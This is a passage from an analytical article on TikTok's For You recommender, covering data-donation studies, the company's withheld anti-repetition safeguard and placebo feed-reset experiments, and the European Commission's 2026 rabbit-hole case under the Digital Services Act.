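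- It shared a creator or hashtag with one of those 50 that the user had liked or watched to the end.
- It shared a hashtag with any earlier video that the user had saved as a favourite or that came from a creator she followed.

Slightly more than half of the videos met this test. To estimate how many would do so by chance, the researchers shuffled videos between users, and 20% still qualified. They subtracted this 20% to get a lower estimate, and concluded that TikTok exploits users' interests in 30% to 50% of early recommendations. For five bots that behaved at random or followed one fixed rule, 31% of videos qualified before any subtraction.

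Subtracting the full 20% removes too much, because chance matches inflate the count only among videos that TikTok did not personalise. If the test catches every personalised video and 20% of the rest, the personalised share x satisfies x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.5, so x is 37.5%. The true share could be higher, because the test misses videos that suit a user's interests but have different creators and hashtags, and some "explore" videos may be personalised in this way.

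The exploit share levelled off after about 100 videos. This may reflect rapid learning, but also the fact that the first videos in a history have fewer earlier videos to match. Many donors were also probably not new to TikTok, since donors already followed 40 accounts on average on the first recorded day.

Vombatkere and colleagues also compared the quarter of users with the highest exploit share to the quarter with the lowest. The first group liked 14% of the videos in their feeds and the second 3%. Videos from followed creators made up 30% of the first group's feeds and 2% of the second's. They concluded that likes and follows are the main drivers of personalisation. But their test counts matches with liked videos and followed creators, so someone who likes more videos will get more "exploit" labels even if TikTok ignores her likes.

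### How use changes over time

Zannettou and colleagues aligned their donors' histories by the first recorded day. Average viewing rose from 107 videos on that day to more than 200 a day after 80 days. Time spent rose from 29 minutes a day to more than 50 after 120 days. These averages leave out days when a donor didn't use TikTok. A person who switched from 30 minutes every day to an hour every other day would therefore appear to have doubled her use. The sample also contains no one who had given up TikTok.

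The Washington Post later assembled a larger collection from its readers. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Spending hours on TikTok?* quotes the newspaper as saying that 1,100 users supplied histories covering roughly 15 million videos over six months in 2024. Gallagher (2025), in *When TikTok Time Adds Up*, gives the Post's results for 800 American users over five months:

| | Light users: start | Light users: after five months | Heavy users: start | Heavy users: after five months |
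|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per day | 32 minutes | 71 minutes | About 4 hours | About 4 hours |
| App openings per day | 4 | 8 | About 20 | About 20 |
| Seconds between swipes | 15.1 | 12.9 | 11.4 | 10.1 |

Light users reached 45 minutes a day after a week and 54 after a month. *How TikTok keeps its users scrolling for hours a day* (Shellen, 2025) quotes the Post's finding that more than three-quarters of people who had typically spent about 30 minutes a day were spending nearly twice as long after a month.

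Some of this increase may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusual measurements to be followed by more typical ones. According to Pasricha's *Analyzing TikTok Usage* (2025), the Post's chart ranks users by their activity at the start. Suppose every user watches either 30 or 90 minutes a day in a given week, with equal probability. Those who start with a 30-minute week will average 60 minutes a day afterwards, although their habits haven't changed.

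By the same logic, people who start with a heavy week should fall from 90 minutes to 60, but the Post's heavy users did not cut back. Light users also kept increasing their use between the first month and the fifth, when one unusual week should no longer have mattered. So at least some of the growth is probably real.

### Mental-health videos

The Post also examined how long different subjects persist in a feed. Its reporters used keywords in transcripts and on-screen text to classify the videos shown to nearly 900 American users. For each video on a subject, they compared the number of similar videos in the 50 before it with the number in the 50 after it. They then averaged the change separately for videos that users watched almost to the end and those they skipped.

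The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'?* (2025), a reprint of the Post's article, reports that users had to skip 2.2 mental-health videos to undo the effect of watching one, compared with 1.3 for videos about cats or politics. For example, if watching one mental-health video added 0.22 such videos to the next 50 and skipping one removed 0.10, it would take 2.2 skips to cancel one full viewing.

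TikTok called the method incomplete and said it did not reflect how the recommender works. The comparison does not rule out other causes. A user who has just received a diagnosis may watch one video about it and then search for more, and the Post's method would attribute the whole increase to the first video. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist who worked with the Post on a parallel project, suggested that a subject may persist because people want it only some of the time. Users may also take longer to skip a personal story than a cat clip, which would give TikTok more watch time even from a skipped video.

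Videos about ADHD first helped Amy Russell, one of the donors, to seek a diagnosis, but she later could not get them off her feed. Mental health still made up only about one in 11 of her videos, a far smaller share than in the feed of the Wall Street Journal's test account kentucky_96.

### Varied feeds and heavy users

*Counting How the Seconds Count* examines the content of 2.65 million videos from 100 donors' histories. The researchers used an AI model to turn each video's images and sound into an embedding, then sorted the embeddings into 100 clusters, such as pets or street interviews. On an average day, TikTok showed a user videos from 52 clusters, but the user spent half their watch time on five. About four of those five were different the next day. Over six months, a user's top five clusters accounted for about a fifth of their watch time.

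These results suggest that most feeds don't settle on one theme. But a ranking of the day's top five can change by chance even if a user's tastes are stable. The clusters reflect format as well as subject. One consists of people talking into microphones, so it could contain both comedy and accounts of depression.

The study's finding that recommendations don't reflect a user's latest actions is based partly on likes. The ten videos before a liked video were more similar to it than the ten after it were. This doesn't show that likes have no effect, since people may tend to like a video at the end of a run of similar ones.

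Yang and colleagues compared donors' histories with their answers to a questionnaire about addiction. The 39 donors they classed as highly likely to be addicted watched for 87 minutes a day, compared with 50 minutes in the least likely group. They returned to the app every four to five hours on average, while the others returned every nine. But both groups' sessions lasted between eight and nine minutes, and both groups finished 29% of their videos, so by this measure the heavier users' feeds did not suit them any better.

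### Does better matching cause heavier use?

Better matching could lead people to use TikTok more, but heavier use also gives TikTok more reactions to learn from, which could improve the matching. A third factor, such as a new commute, could increase use first and improve matching later. Knowing which change came first therefore doesn't show whether it caused the other.

Zannettou and colleagues found mixed evidence of better matching. Over 120 days, the share of videos that donors liked rose from 6% to 12% for creators they didn't follow, and from 12% to 18% for those they did. But the share they watched to the end stayed at about 45%. The Post's figures also show that light users spent less time on each video as their use grew. At the rates in the table, they went from about 127 videos a day to 330.

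This counts against the simple explanation that people stay longer because TikTok finds more videos they want to finish. TikTok may still be getting better at matching videos to users, since users may become pickier as the feed improves. Zannettou and colleagues also suggest that TikTok may deliberately mix in videos that users are likely to skip, to keep them coming back, but they have no direct evidence of this.

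*Counting How the Seconds Count* found that, as the months passed, users spent more time watching TikTok and were shown videos with fewer likes. The researchers interpret this as a sign that TikTok was learning users' niche interests. However, they collected the like counts after the donations, so videos from the end of a history may have had less time to attract likes.

Two randomised experiments could separate the effects:

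1. To test whether matching increases use, researchers could hide a third of the videos in each participant's feed for a month. For half the participants, they would hide the videos that best fit the person's history, and for the rest a random third. If the second group watched for longer, better matching would be the likely cause.
2. To test whether use improves matching, researchers could pay a random half of participants to watch for only 15 minutes a day for a month. Everyone would then rate descriptions of their next 200 recommendations. Higher ratings from the unrestricted group would suggest that heavier use had improved the match.

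The first experiment is technically possible. *Counting How the Seconds Count* used a browser extension to hide a random 30% of videos in one of two ten-minute sessions, without telling participants. The 34 people in the online version rated that session 4.79 out of 7 for engagement, compared with 5.26 for the normal feed. Hiding 5% made no detectable difference in another group. The researchers suspect that larger gaps disrupt how TikTok spaces out similar videos. Both groups in the proposed experiment would have such gaps, though hiding the best matches might disrupt the spacing differently.

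Researchers can also build their own feed. *WatchLens* (2026) used a custom video platform to compare recommendations from the current video's category with a mixture from five categories. Each participant used both versions, in an order balanced between groups with similar viewing habits. This approach gives researchers full control over the feed, but a library of 1,000 popular videos is a poor substitute for TikTok's.

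Bots can also help separate the recommender's influence from the user's own choices. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), four bots first watched the same videos. One then continued to imitate a user, while the others chose from YouTube's recommendations by fixed rules. The researchers estimated the effect of the user's preferences from the difference between what the imitating bot and the others watched.

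Experiments on matching would be most informative with people who had never used TikTok, since a regular user's recommendations already reflect their tastes. *Tick‐Tock, the Time Has Come*, a commentary on eating-disorder research, recommends collecting histories from new users. The samples would need to be large because viewing time varies widely between people. If it varied as much as it did among Zannettou's donors, the first experiment would need about 600 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five minutes a day.

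## TikTok's tools against repetitive feeds and its experiments on them

TikTok can run the randomised experiments that outside researchers can only propose. It has run some on its tools against repetitive feeds, and a leaked review and a lawsuit have revealed how it treated the control groups. Those users did not get the tools, and the effect of going without one depends on which part of the recommender it changes.

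### What each tool changes

In March 2023 two TikTok managers, Grover and Wang, announced a button that refreshes the For You feed and described the company's other tools against repetitive feeds. One tool, dispersion, automatically limits how often videos on the same theme appear. Users control the rest. TikTok has not published how the tools work internally, so the entries marked "probably" are inferences.

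| Tool | Candidates | Scores | Stored history | Model parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion | Replaces some | No direct change | No direct change | No direct change |
| "Not interested" | Removes some creators or sounds | Probably lowers some | Probably adds the tap | Probably, through training |
| Keyword filter | Removes matching videos | No direct change | No direct change | No direct change |
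| Refresh | Starts again with a new user's videos | Probably ignores old history for a time | Does not delete it | No known change |

Dispersion detects repeated themes, such as sadness or extreme dieting, among the videos eligible for recommendation and replaces some of the videos on those themes with videos about other topics. Suppose the eight highest-scoring videos include six sad ones and the rule allows two. The user sees two sad videos and six others, but the ranking model still predicts that she would watch the sad ones longest, so TikTok has to apply the rule again to the next eight. According to Grover and Wang, TikTok limits such videos rather than banning them because experts say that seeing how others cope can help people, especially teenagers.

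Tapping "not interested" lets a user skip future videos from a particular creator or with a particular sound. This doesn't block a theme such as sadness, since thousands of other creators also post sad videos. But TikTok lists the tap among the reactions it predicts, and a model must train on taps to learn to predict them. The tap is therefore probably used as a label, as a like is, and can change the user's embedding. If so, a short sync interval would help this tool work faster. The tap can also conflict with other signals, because someone who watches a sad video for 20 seconds before tapping adds to its watch time.

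A keyword filter blocks videos that use chosen hashtags or phrases, so it misses sad videos that don't use them. It doesn't correct the model's predictions, and the blocked videos can return as soon as the user deletes the filter.

All these tools affect training indirectly, because the model gets no reactions to videos that the user never sees.

### Why a reset wears off

After a refresh, the user's feed looks as if she had just signed up, and the recommender starts learning from her new interactions. The accounts she follows and her filters stay in place. Salvatore Romano of AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that studies algorithms, told the Mozilla Foundation that a refresh deletes no data from TikTok's servers. He said the feed shows new topics for a while and then returns to the old ones.

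Even after a reset that deleted everything, a feed could become repetitive again. Kentucky's complaint against TikTok (2024) quotes an internal presentation that describes how a new user's feed develops. The app requests videos in "loads" of eight. As the user shows an interest, the system recommends more and more similar videos until the feed has "converged".

The feed of kentucky_96, a Wall Street Journal test account, narrowed in this way within 28 loads, or 36 minutes. A user who refreshes her feed but keeps lingering on sad videos could have a similarly narrow feed again the same evening.

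A reset changes where the model starts learning, but the ranking formula still rewards the same reactions. In the earlier example of a user who follows the model's prediction, a reset might lower the prediction for baking lessons from 0.4 to 0.2, but retraining would bring it back up, and faster updates would do this sooner.

The outcome can differ if the user behaves differently during the break. Some of Amnesty International's test accounts got more varied feeds after they stopped rewatching mental-health videos. Romano advises people to search for and watch videos on other topics, or to open a second account. A second account starts with no history, but the same formula ranks its videos.

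### The users without the safeguard

In December 2021 TikTok announced that it was testing ways to break up runs of videos on subjects such as extreme dieting and loneliness. By early 2022 it had introduced the change for 90% of American users. Bloomberg Businessweek's *TikTok Withheld a Safety Feature From Millions* (Carville, 2026) revealed that the company kept the other 10%, about 15 million people, on the old version as a control group. The same users stayed in that group for six months or a year.

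Carville's source was a 14-page internal review from March 2023, which remains under a court-ordered seal. TikTok's safety and algorithm teams wrote it after Businessweek asked about a 16-year-old boy in New York who died by suicide in February 2022. The reviewers wrote that TikTok had randomly placed his account in the control group on 25 January, so the safeguard did not apply to him "by design".

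They examined the 7,563 videos that TikTok had shown him in his last two weeks, about 540 a day. They put 73% in a broad group that didn't break TikTok's rules: accounts by suicide survivors, mental-health struggles, suicide awareness, and loneliness or sadness over a breakup. These could include messages of support as well as despair. Almost 10% did break the rules, which prohibit promoting or normalising suicide and self-harm. Those videos were mainly a failure of moderation, since TikTok should not have recommended them to anyone.

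The reviewers concluded that the account was in a filter bubble, their term for repetitive recommendations on one theme. Many of the boy's searches were about sport and comedy, but he had also searched for songs about loneliness and hopelessness, and the reviewers thought those searches had probably triggered the repetition.

None of this establishes why he died. A distressed person may seek out sad videos, and such videos may deepen distress, but one viewing history is not enough to distinguish these effects. It also cannot show what he would have seen with the safeguard switched on.

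TikTok told Businessweek that the experiment was a routine test of whether safety changes worked as intended, and that it had since refined its methods, but it didn't explain how. It said it was "deeply committed" to users' safety and expressed sympathy for bereaved families. In May 2023, two months after the review, it had told Congress that it did not believe using the platform had caused suicides. When Congress asked whether A/B tests had harmed users, TikTok replied that its content rules also apply during tests and did not mention this experiment. A judge dismissed the parents' wrongful-death suit in 2025, after TikTok argued that federal law shielded it from liability. Their appeal is pending.

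The reviewers recommended shrinking the control group to less than 1% of users and keeping the same people in it for only seven days. According to an update to the review, even a group one-tenth the size had left at least 1.8 million Americans without the safeguard. Rotation also exposes more users to the risk, since about 41% would spend at least one week in the group within a year if TikTok drew a new random 1% every week.

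### What the control group was for

If sad videos became rarer after the launch, the cause might be the safeguard or the end of winter. The season also affects a control group without the safeguard, so a difference between the two groups suggests that the safeguard had an effect. Without this comparison, TikTok might keep a safeguard that did nothing.

In what it called a "backtest", TikTok launched the change for most people and withheld it from the rest, whereas companies often test a new feature on a few users first. According to *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See*, a commentary on the case, the 90/10 split suggests that TikTok already expected the change to help. If so, TikTok had less of the uncertainty that usually justifies a control group. In TikTok's defence, the control group was no worse off than everyone had been before the launch, and people with the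 safeguard probably still saw some depressing videos.

A former team leader in TikTok's trust and safety department told Carville that such tests are common in the industry. He thought this one had too large a control group and should have excluded minors and dangerous content such as suicide videos.

The size a control group needs to be depends on what TikTok wants to measure. Suppose sad videos dominate the feeds of 2% of users in a week, and the safeguard halves that figure. With about 2,300 people in each group, TikTok would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the problem affected only one user in 10,000, TikTok would need about 470,000 people in each group, which is still a small fraction of 15 million.

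Small changes in how often people open the app are much harder to detect. Suppose users open it on 20 days a month on average, with a standard deviation of 10 days. With the same 80% chance of success, engineers could detect a change of about 0.04% in active days using a control group of 15 million, or about 0.11% using one of 1.5 million. A typical ByteDance improvement is 0.05%. Engineers can use smaller groups if they adjust for each user's earlier activity, but a group of 15 million still makes far more sense for measuring engagement than for checking whether the safeguard reduced repetition.

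This fits the internal review, which called the decision "a delicate balance" between safety and measuring the effect on daily active users and other core metrics. It also supports the former team leader's complaint about the group's size. The recommended seven-day limit would protect individuals better, but TikTok would miss effects on retention that take months to appear.

### A reset button that did nothing

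New York's attorney general, Letitia James, alleges that in 2023 TikTok repeatedly gave non-working versions of its feed reset to thousands of people who had chosen to use it, including teenagers and children. Her complaint, which calls the tool "Algo Refresh", became public on 7 October 2026 (Jones, 2026, *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*). According to the complaint, these users believed they had reset their feeds, but their recommendations did not change. TikTok allegedly compared them with users who got the working version to see how the reset affected time on the platform and advertising revenue.

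According to the complaint, a product manager for digital well-being objected in an internal chat that users might find the test misleading. The manager wrote that the feature was about "algorithm transparency and control" and that a placebo group "completely conflicts with that".

Randomising among people who press the reset button separates the effect of the reset from the reasons for wanting one. People who reset their feeds are probably unhappier with them than other users are, so a simple comparison of the two groups would mix these up. If TikTok had instead given the button to a random half of all users and only 2% of them had pressed it, the average effect would have been 50 times smaller, and the test would have needed about 2,500 times as many people.

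That explains why TikTok might want to randomise after the tap, but not why it would need to deceive anyone. It could have told half the users that the reset would start in a week, then compared the groups in the meantime. A placebo can also separate the effect of new recommendations from the effect of feeling in control, but participants in medical trials normally agree beforehand that they might get one. A TikTok user who unknowingly gets a placebo may conclude that her feed cannot change and stop trying to change it.

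This objection is stronger in one respect than the objection to the 10% group, because people in the placebo group had asked for a different feed and thought they had received it, while users in the 10% group had no reason to think they had changed anything.

TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations. Its spokesperson said that, like most companies, it regularly tests new features to see how they work in the real world. In a court filing quoted in Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026), the company confirmed that some users in its tests may have "continued to receive the original experience", but denied that this made the platform less safe for them. New York also alleges that TikTok misled users by promising a reset when the change was only temporary. The case is still pending, though TikTok settled a similar one with Alabama in September.

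### The results remain sealed

The public does not know how the 2021 safeguard affected engagement. Carville's article gives no figures for daily active users, time spent or the amount of repetition in the two groups, and the review is under seal. New York's allegations, as reported in October, list what TikTok measured in the reset tests but not the results. The closest published figure is for another tool, the screen-time prompt, which reduced teenagers' use by 1.4%.

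On 19 August 2026 two US senators, Blackburn and Blumenthal (2026), asked TikTok and its American joint venture for the complete results. They accepted that testing a feature's effectiveness is common practice, but objected that TikTok had measured engagement and included minors. Their 13 questions, due for reply by 1 September, also covered:

- every metric TikTok used, including watch time, retention and advertising revenue
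- whether TikTok assessed the risk to minors before the test
- whether it had ever dropped or weakened a safety feature because of its effect on engagement
- every US experiment since 2019 that withheld or reduced a protection
- whether any such experiment on minors was still running.

The sealed figures would help show how much TikTok gains from repetition. If people with the safeguard watched less, repetition probably helped the company's metrics and the safeguard hurt them. If those people watched more, the old ranking probably gave too little weight to how much boredom drives people away.

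Either result is plausible. TikTok's engineers had warned in "Algo 101" that repetition bores people, and Kentucky's complaint cites internal surveys in which users gave "not knowing what the next video will be" as one of the main reasons they struggled to manage their time on the app. A more varied feed could therefore protect someone from a run of sad videos and also keep them watching longer.

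## The European Union's case against TikTok's design

The results of TikTok's safety tests remain sealed in the United States, but the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, can demand internal data from the company. The Commission has been investigating TikTok since February 2024. In November 2026 it provisionally concluded that the For You feed breaks EU law and said that TikTok should stop using watch time to choose videos.

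### What the law requires

The case is based on the Digital Services Act (DSA), whose strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. TikTok has about 170 million. Article 34 requires these platforms to assess each year the "systemic risks" arising from their design, functioning or use. These include foreseeable harm to children's rights, public health and mental well-being, as Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026) explains. Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks, which may include changing the recommender.

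The Commission therefore has to show that TikTok assessed a foreseeable risk badly or did too little about it, but it doesn't have to prove that TikTok made a particular user ill.

Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling, which in EU law means automatically evaluating personal data to predict things such as a person's interests or behaviour. Since August 2023 TikTok has let European users switch personalisation off. When they do, the For You feed shows videos that are popular locally and worldwide.

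A feed without profiling could still rank videos by watch time, but it would have to use the average across viewers. If people watch a sad clip for 8 seconds on average and a baking lesson for 12, the lesson ranks higher even for a user who would watch the sad clip for 30. Her feed then no longer adapts to her behaviour. But she has to find the setting that turns off profiling, and she loses personal recommendations on every other subject too.

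A DSA case can end in a fine after these steps:

1. The Commission opens formal proceedings and gathers evidence.
2. If it suspects a breach, it issues preliminary findings, which are provisional charges.
3. The company examines the file, replies in writing and can propose remedies. The Commission also consults the European Board for Digital Services, an advisory group, according to Euronews (2026).
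4. The Commission can make the company's commitments binding or issue a non-compliance decision, with a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The company can challenge a decision in the EU's courts.

ByteDance doesn't publish its turnover. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) mentions reports that the company hoped for as much as $186 billion in 2025, and 6% of that would be about $11 billion.

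### From TikTok Lite to minors' accounts

The Commission opened its main proceedings on 19 February 2024. According to IT-Online, they cover addictive design, rabbit holes and the protection of minors, and originally also covered advertising and researchers' access to data.

A separate case followed in April 2024, when TikTok launched TikTok Lite, a slimmed-down version of the app, in France and Spain. Users earned points for tasks such as watching videos, liking them and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for rewards such as shopping vouchers. TikTok was therefore rewarding some of the same reactions that its ranking formula counts. The Commission objected that TikTok had not assessed the risk of addiction before the launch and threatened to suspend the rewards programme. TikTok suspended it within days, and in August 2024 made a binding commitment to withdraw it from the EU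 and not to replace it with a similar one.

In December 2025, TikTok also settled the advertising part of the main case by making commitments. Neither settlement required TikTok to change how the For You feed ranks videos.

The European Commission's preliminary findings on TikTok's addictive design, issued on 6 February 2026, concern infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the Commission objected that users can easily dismiss the screen-time tools and that parental controls demand time and skill from parents. It wanted TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt the recommender.

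The Commission also said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it. ByteDance treats a rise in active days during an A/B test as a main sign that a new model has succeeded, but a risk assessment could treat the same rise as a warning.

Officials overstated parts of the case. RTÉ's *European Commission accuses TikTok of creating 'addictive design'* reported their claim that the recommender was designed only to increase time in the app. Time spent was one of the main aims in the leaked document, but the formula also gives weight to likes and comments, and TikTok says it also predicts "Not Interested" taps. In the transcript of the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 06/02/2026* (2026), a spokesman says that most of TikTok's 170 million EU users are children, which cannot be right because the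 EU has only about 80 million people under 18.

On 24 July 2026 the Commission issued findings on minors' accounts. A spokesman said in *EU finds TikTok violates its digital rule book* (2026) that children aged 13 to 15 could easily switch their accounts from private to public, and that anyone on the internet could see the accounts of 16- and 17-year-olds. These charges concern who can see and contact children, so they have little bearing on how the feed ranks videos.

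### The rabbit-hole findings

The findings of 6 November 2026 concern the recommender itself. The European Commission's notice, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, describes a feedback loop in which the more a user interacts with a type of video, the more similar videos the feed recommends. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), which quotes the longer press release, adds that the system treats, for example, repeated watching or liking of weight-loss videos as a positive sign of interest. The Commission alleges that TikTok assessed this risk inadequately and failed to take effective measures against it.

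According to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026), officials told reporters that they had obtained internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. One official said that the tests had not really needed access to the exact algorithm. The officials kept their methods secret so that platforms could not game the tests.

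That secrecy makes the evidence hard to judge from outside. The data donors in an earlier study watched around 200 videos a day, so 20,000 videos is about what 100 such people see in one day. That is a small sample for estimating how many of 170 million users end up in rabbit holes, but it could be enough to test a safeguard. If investigators had collected half the videos from accounts that tapped "not interested" and half from accounts that didn't, they could probably have detected a fall in the share of sad videos from 18% to 16%. It is not known whether they made such a comparison.

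The investigators deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, including trends such as "what I eat in a day" and "SkinnyTok". One official called this the "least harmful" category. The choice makes the case harder to prove, because most of the videos have nothing wrong with them individually. But TikTok also can't answer the charge by promising to delete more videos. If the harm comes from seeing hundreds of similar videos in a row, the remedy has to change the order or mix of videos. Amnesty International had earlier used test accounts to show that such runs can develop within hours.

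The Commission's view of TikTok's existing tools is largely negative:

- Dispersion does not reduce repetition enough.
- Refreshing the feed helps only briefly.
- Tapping "not interested" stops working after a while.

If the tools leave the ranking formula unchanged, lingering on sad videos after a refresh or a tap would bring similar videos back into the feed, which would explain these results. The Commission similarly says that the algorithm puts viewing time ahead of the user's choice to see less of something.

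TikTok's own risk assessment for 2025 supports part of the case. In it, the company acknowledged that recommendations may narrow what people see, and that repeatedly viewing permitted videos may harm their well-being. It calls such material "Concentrated Content". *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) found that TikTok did not rate this risk separately. Instead, it rated a whole category that also included extended use and social comparison as "Medium-High" before safeguards and "Medium" after them.

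Isola's most damaging point is that TikTok's evidence doesn't establish that improvement. TikTok cited the removal of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion works on videos that don't break the rules, so the number of removals doesn't measure whether a user still gets a fifth sad video in a row. TikTok also reported how many people used its controls, without showing what happened to their feeds. It may have better figures, since it ran large experiments on dispersion, but it didn't include any in the report.

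### Taking watch time out of the formula

The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to explicit preferences and to stop using viewing time to recommend videos. The leaked ranking formula makes these demands easier to compare. Suppose a user has tapped "not interested" on several sad videos but still lingers on them, and the formula subtracts 50 points for each expected tap. The weights and predictions are again invented.

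| Reaction | Weight | Sad clip: prediction | Sad clip: points | Baking lesson: prediction | Baking lesson: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| Comment | 20 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Watch time | 1 per second | 30 s | 30.0 | 12 s | 12.0 |
| Play | 1 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| "Not interested" | −50 | 0.20 | −10.0 | 0.02 | −1.0 |
| Total | | | 21.6 | | 12.8 |
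| Total without watch time | | | −8.4 | | 0.8 |

The model predicts that the user will reject one in five sad clips like this one, but the clip still ranks first because its 30 points for watch time outweigh the 10-point penalty. TikTok could change the order by doubling the penalty to 100 points per tap. The baking lesson would then lead by 11.8 points to 11.6, with watch time still in the formula. If TikTok instead set V(playtime) to zero, the lesson would lead clearly even with the smaller penalty.

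Setting that weight to zero would leave watch time in other parts of the system. TikTok also predicts whether a user will finish or skip a video, which is closely related to watch time. The ranking model can use past watch time as an input, so if people who linger on sad clips also tend to like them, lingering would still raise P(like). And if engineers kept choosing weights and models by their effect on time in the app, they would favour the remaining reactions that correlate with longer use. An effective ban would have to specify which of these uses it covers.

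A ban on every use of viewing time would most affect people who watch without tapping anything. The Wall Street Journal's test account kentucky_96 showed an interest in sadness only by lingering on videos, so a recommender that ignored lingering could not have learned that interest. It would also learn harmless interests more slowly, because users tap "like" on only a small share of what they watch, and updates made every few minutes would have fewer informative reactions to use.

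The change would do less for someone who often likes sad videos. *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), from the German digital rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, points out that people may like or share a video because they think its subject deserves attention, without wanting to see more of it. P(like) × V(like) gives the video the same points either way. Asking users directly, "Do you want to see more of this?", would measure preference better, although few might answer.

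Even without watch time, the recommender would still be myopic.

### Update speed is not among the charges

The Commission's February and November notices do not mention how often TikTok retrains its models or sends new parameters to the ones that serve users. The full findings, which are confidential, may discuss this, but the published charges don't depend on it. The loop the Commission describes could occur through the model's inputs even if TikTok updated the parameters only once a week.

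Fast updates could help some of the proposed remedies, since they may let a "not interested" tap take effect sooner. The user would benefit little, however, if watch time still outweighed the tap.

The Commission also wants TikTok to test the algorithm regularly. With a sync interval of five minutes, TikTok would deploy 288 slightly different versions every day, far too many to test individually. Regular tests could instead follow a set of accounts for several weeks while the model changed, which would also show whether their feeds gradually narrowed.

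### TikTok's defence and the word "addictive"

TikTok called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they distorted its platform's architecture, according to *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026). The company said it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. In its statement, it did not specify any errors in the findings.

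The company defended itself in more detail in February, calling the findings on addictive design "categorically false and entirely meritless". It told RTÉ that users aged 13 to 17 have a default screen-time limit of 60 minutes a day. If they use the app after 10 p.m., a guided meditation interrupts their feed, and a more forceful prompt follows if they continue. TikTok stops push notifications at 9 p.m. for 13- to 15-year-olds and at 10 p.m. for 16- and 17-year-olds. This list doesn't cover the tools' effects. According to Kentucky's complaint, the 60-minute prompt had a tiny effect, which fits the Commission's view that such tools are easy to dismiss.

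TikTok also argues that scientists do not agree on the effects of screen time. It quoted a 2025 UNICEF study that found "no clear evidence that screen time directly harms children's mental health". According to the study, more screen time can be weakly linked to more exposure to harmful content and abuse.

This objection to treating every extra hour on TikTok as damage is reasonable, but a small average effect can include serious harm to a few people. If heavy use lowered well-being by a full standard deviation in 2% of children and did not affect the rest, the average effect would be only 0.02 standard deviations, which would be hard to detect in most studies. The argument is also less relevant to the November charges, which concern what users see. UNICEF's researchers concluded that the risk of encountering harm online does not depend mainly on time spent there. The Commission could accept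 that conclusion and still object to TikTok showing someone videos about extreme dieting for an hour.

The duty to assess a foreseeable risk applies even when scientists disagree about it. Their disagreement matters more for the remedy, because Article 35 requires measures to be proportionate, and removing infinite scroll for every adult is hard to justify if the expected benefit is tiny.

Lawyers and researchers have questioned the standard behind the February findings. Edward Taelman, a partner at the law firm Crowell & Moring, said the Commission was effectively telling TikTok to design a less "attractive" app, and that the outcome would largely determine how far the Commission's powers extend under the DSA. Carolina Are, a social media researcher at the London School of Economics, told Stokel-Walker that courts and policymakers now want to test whether "addictive" is the correct term.

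The DSA's preamble mentions addictive behaviour, but Articles 34 and 35 do not specify how many minutes or app openings make use compulsive. Someone who opens TikTok 20 times a day may be unable to stop or may simply enjoy it. Frequent opening is still sensible to examine, because it distinguished the likely addicted users in the data-donation study by Yang and colleagues, while session length did not.

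In the November case, investigators can count how many similar videos a feed shows and check whether the number falls when a user asks for fewer. They still have to decide which themes are risky and how much repetition is too much, and TikTok can contest both decisions.

The Commission does not appear to have issued a decision or accepted commitments on any of the three 2026 findings by early December. AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026) mentions a possible fine in 2027. In the Commission's case against the social network X, almost 17 months passed between the preliminary findings in July 2024 and the €120 million fine in December 2025. At that pace, the November charges against TikTok would not be resolved by autumn 2027. The Commission could act sooner by ordering interim measures, which the DSA allows where there is a risk of serious harm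 to users.

### The KIDS Act

On 17 September 2026 the Commission proposed a law that would apply some of these ideas to all platforms. In the title of the European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, "KIDS Act" stands for "Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy". Most news coverage focused on the proposal's age limits. Children under 13 generally could not have their own accounts on social media or video-sharing platforms, and those aged 13 and 14 could have only a "mini account" that a parent sets up. Platforms would have to limit use of the mini account to an hour a day, according to Smalley (2026), in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*. From 15, teenagers could open an account themselves.

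The lawyer Stephan Dreyer argues in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* that the attention to age has obscured the proposal's extensive design rules. Article 9 would forbid social media and video platforms to operate in ways intended or likely to encourage compulsive use by minors, for example through autoplay or endless feeds without meaningful breaks. Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* that platforms would have to apply the design rules to every user unless they had established that the user was over 18. Adults who had not proved their age would therefore get the protections too.

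The proposal would also bar platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials told Martin that the TikTok investigation directly inspired this rule. TikTok could argue that it does not rely solely on engagement, because the formula in the example above already includes a penalty for "not interested" taps, but the sad clip still ranks first under that formula. The November demand to disable viewing time is much stricter, but it applies to only one company and is still provisional.

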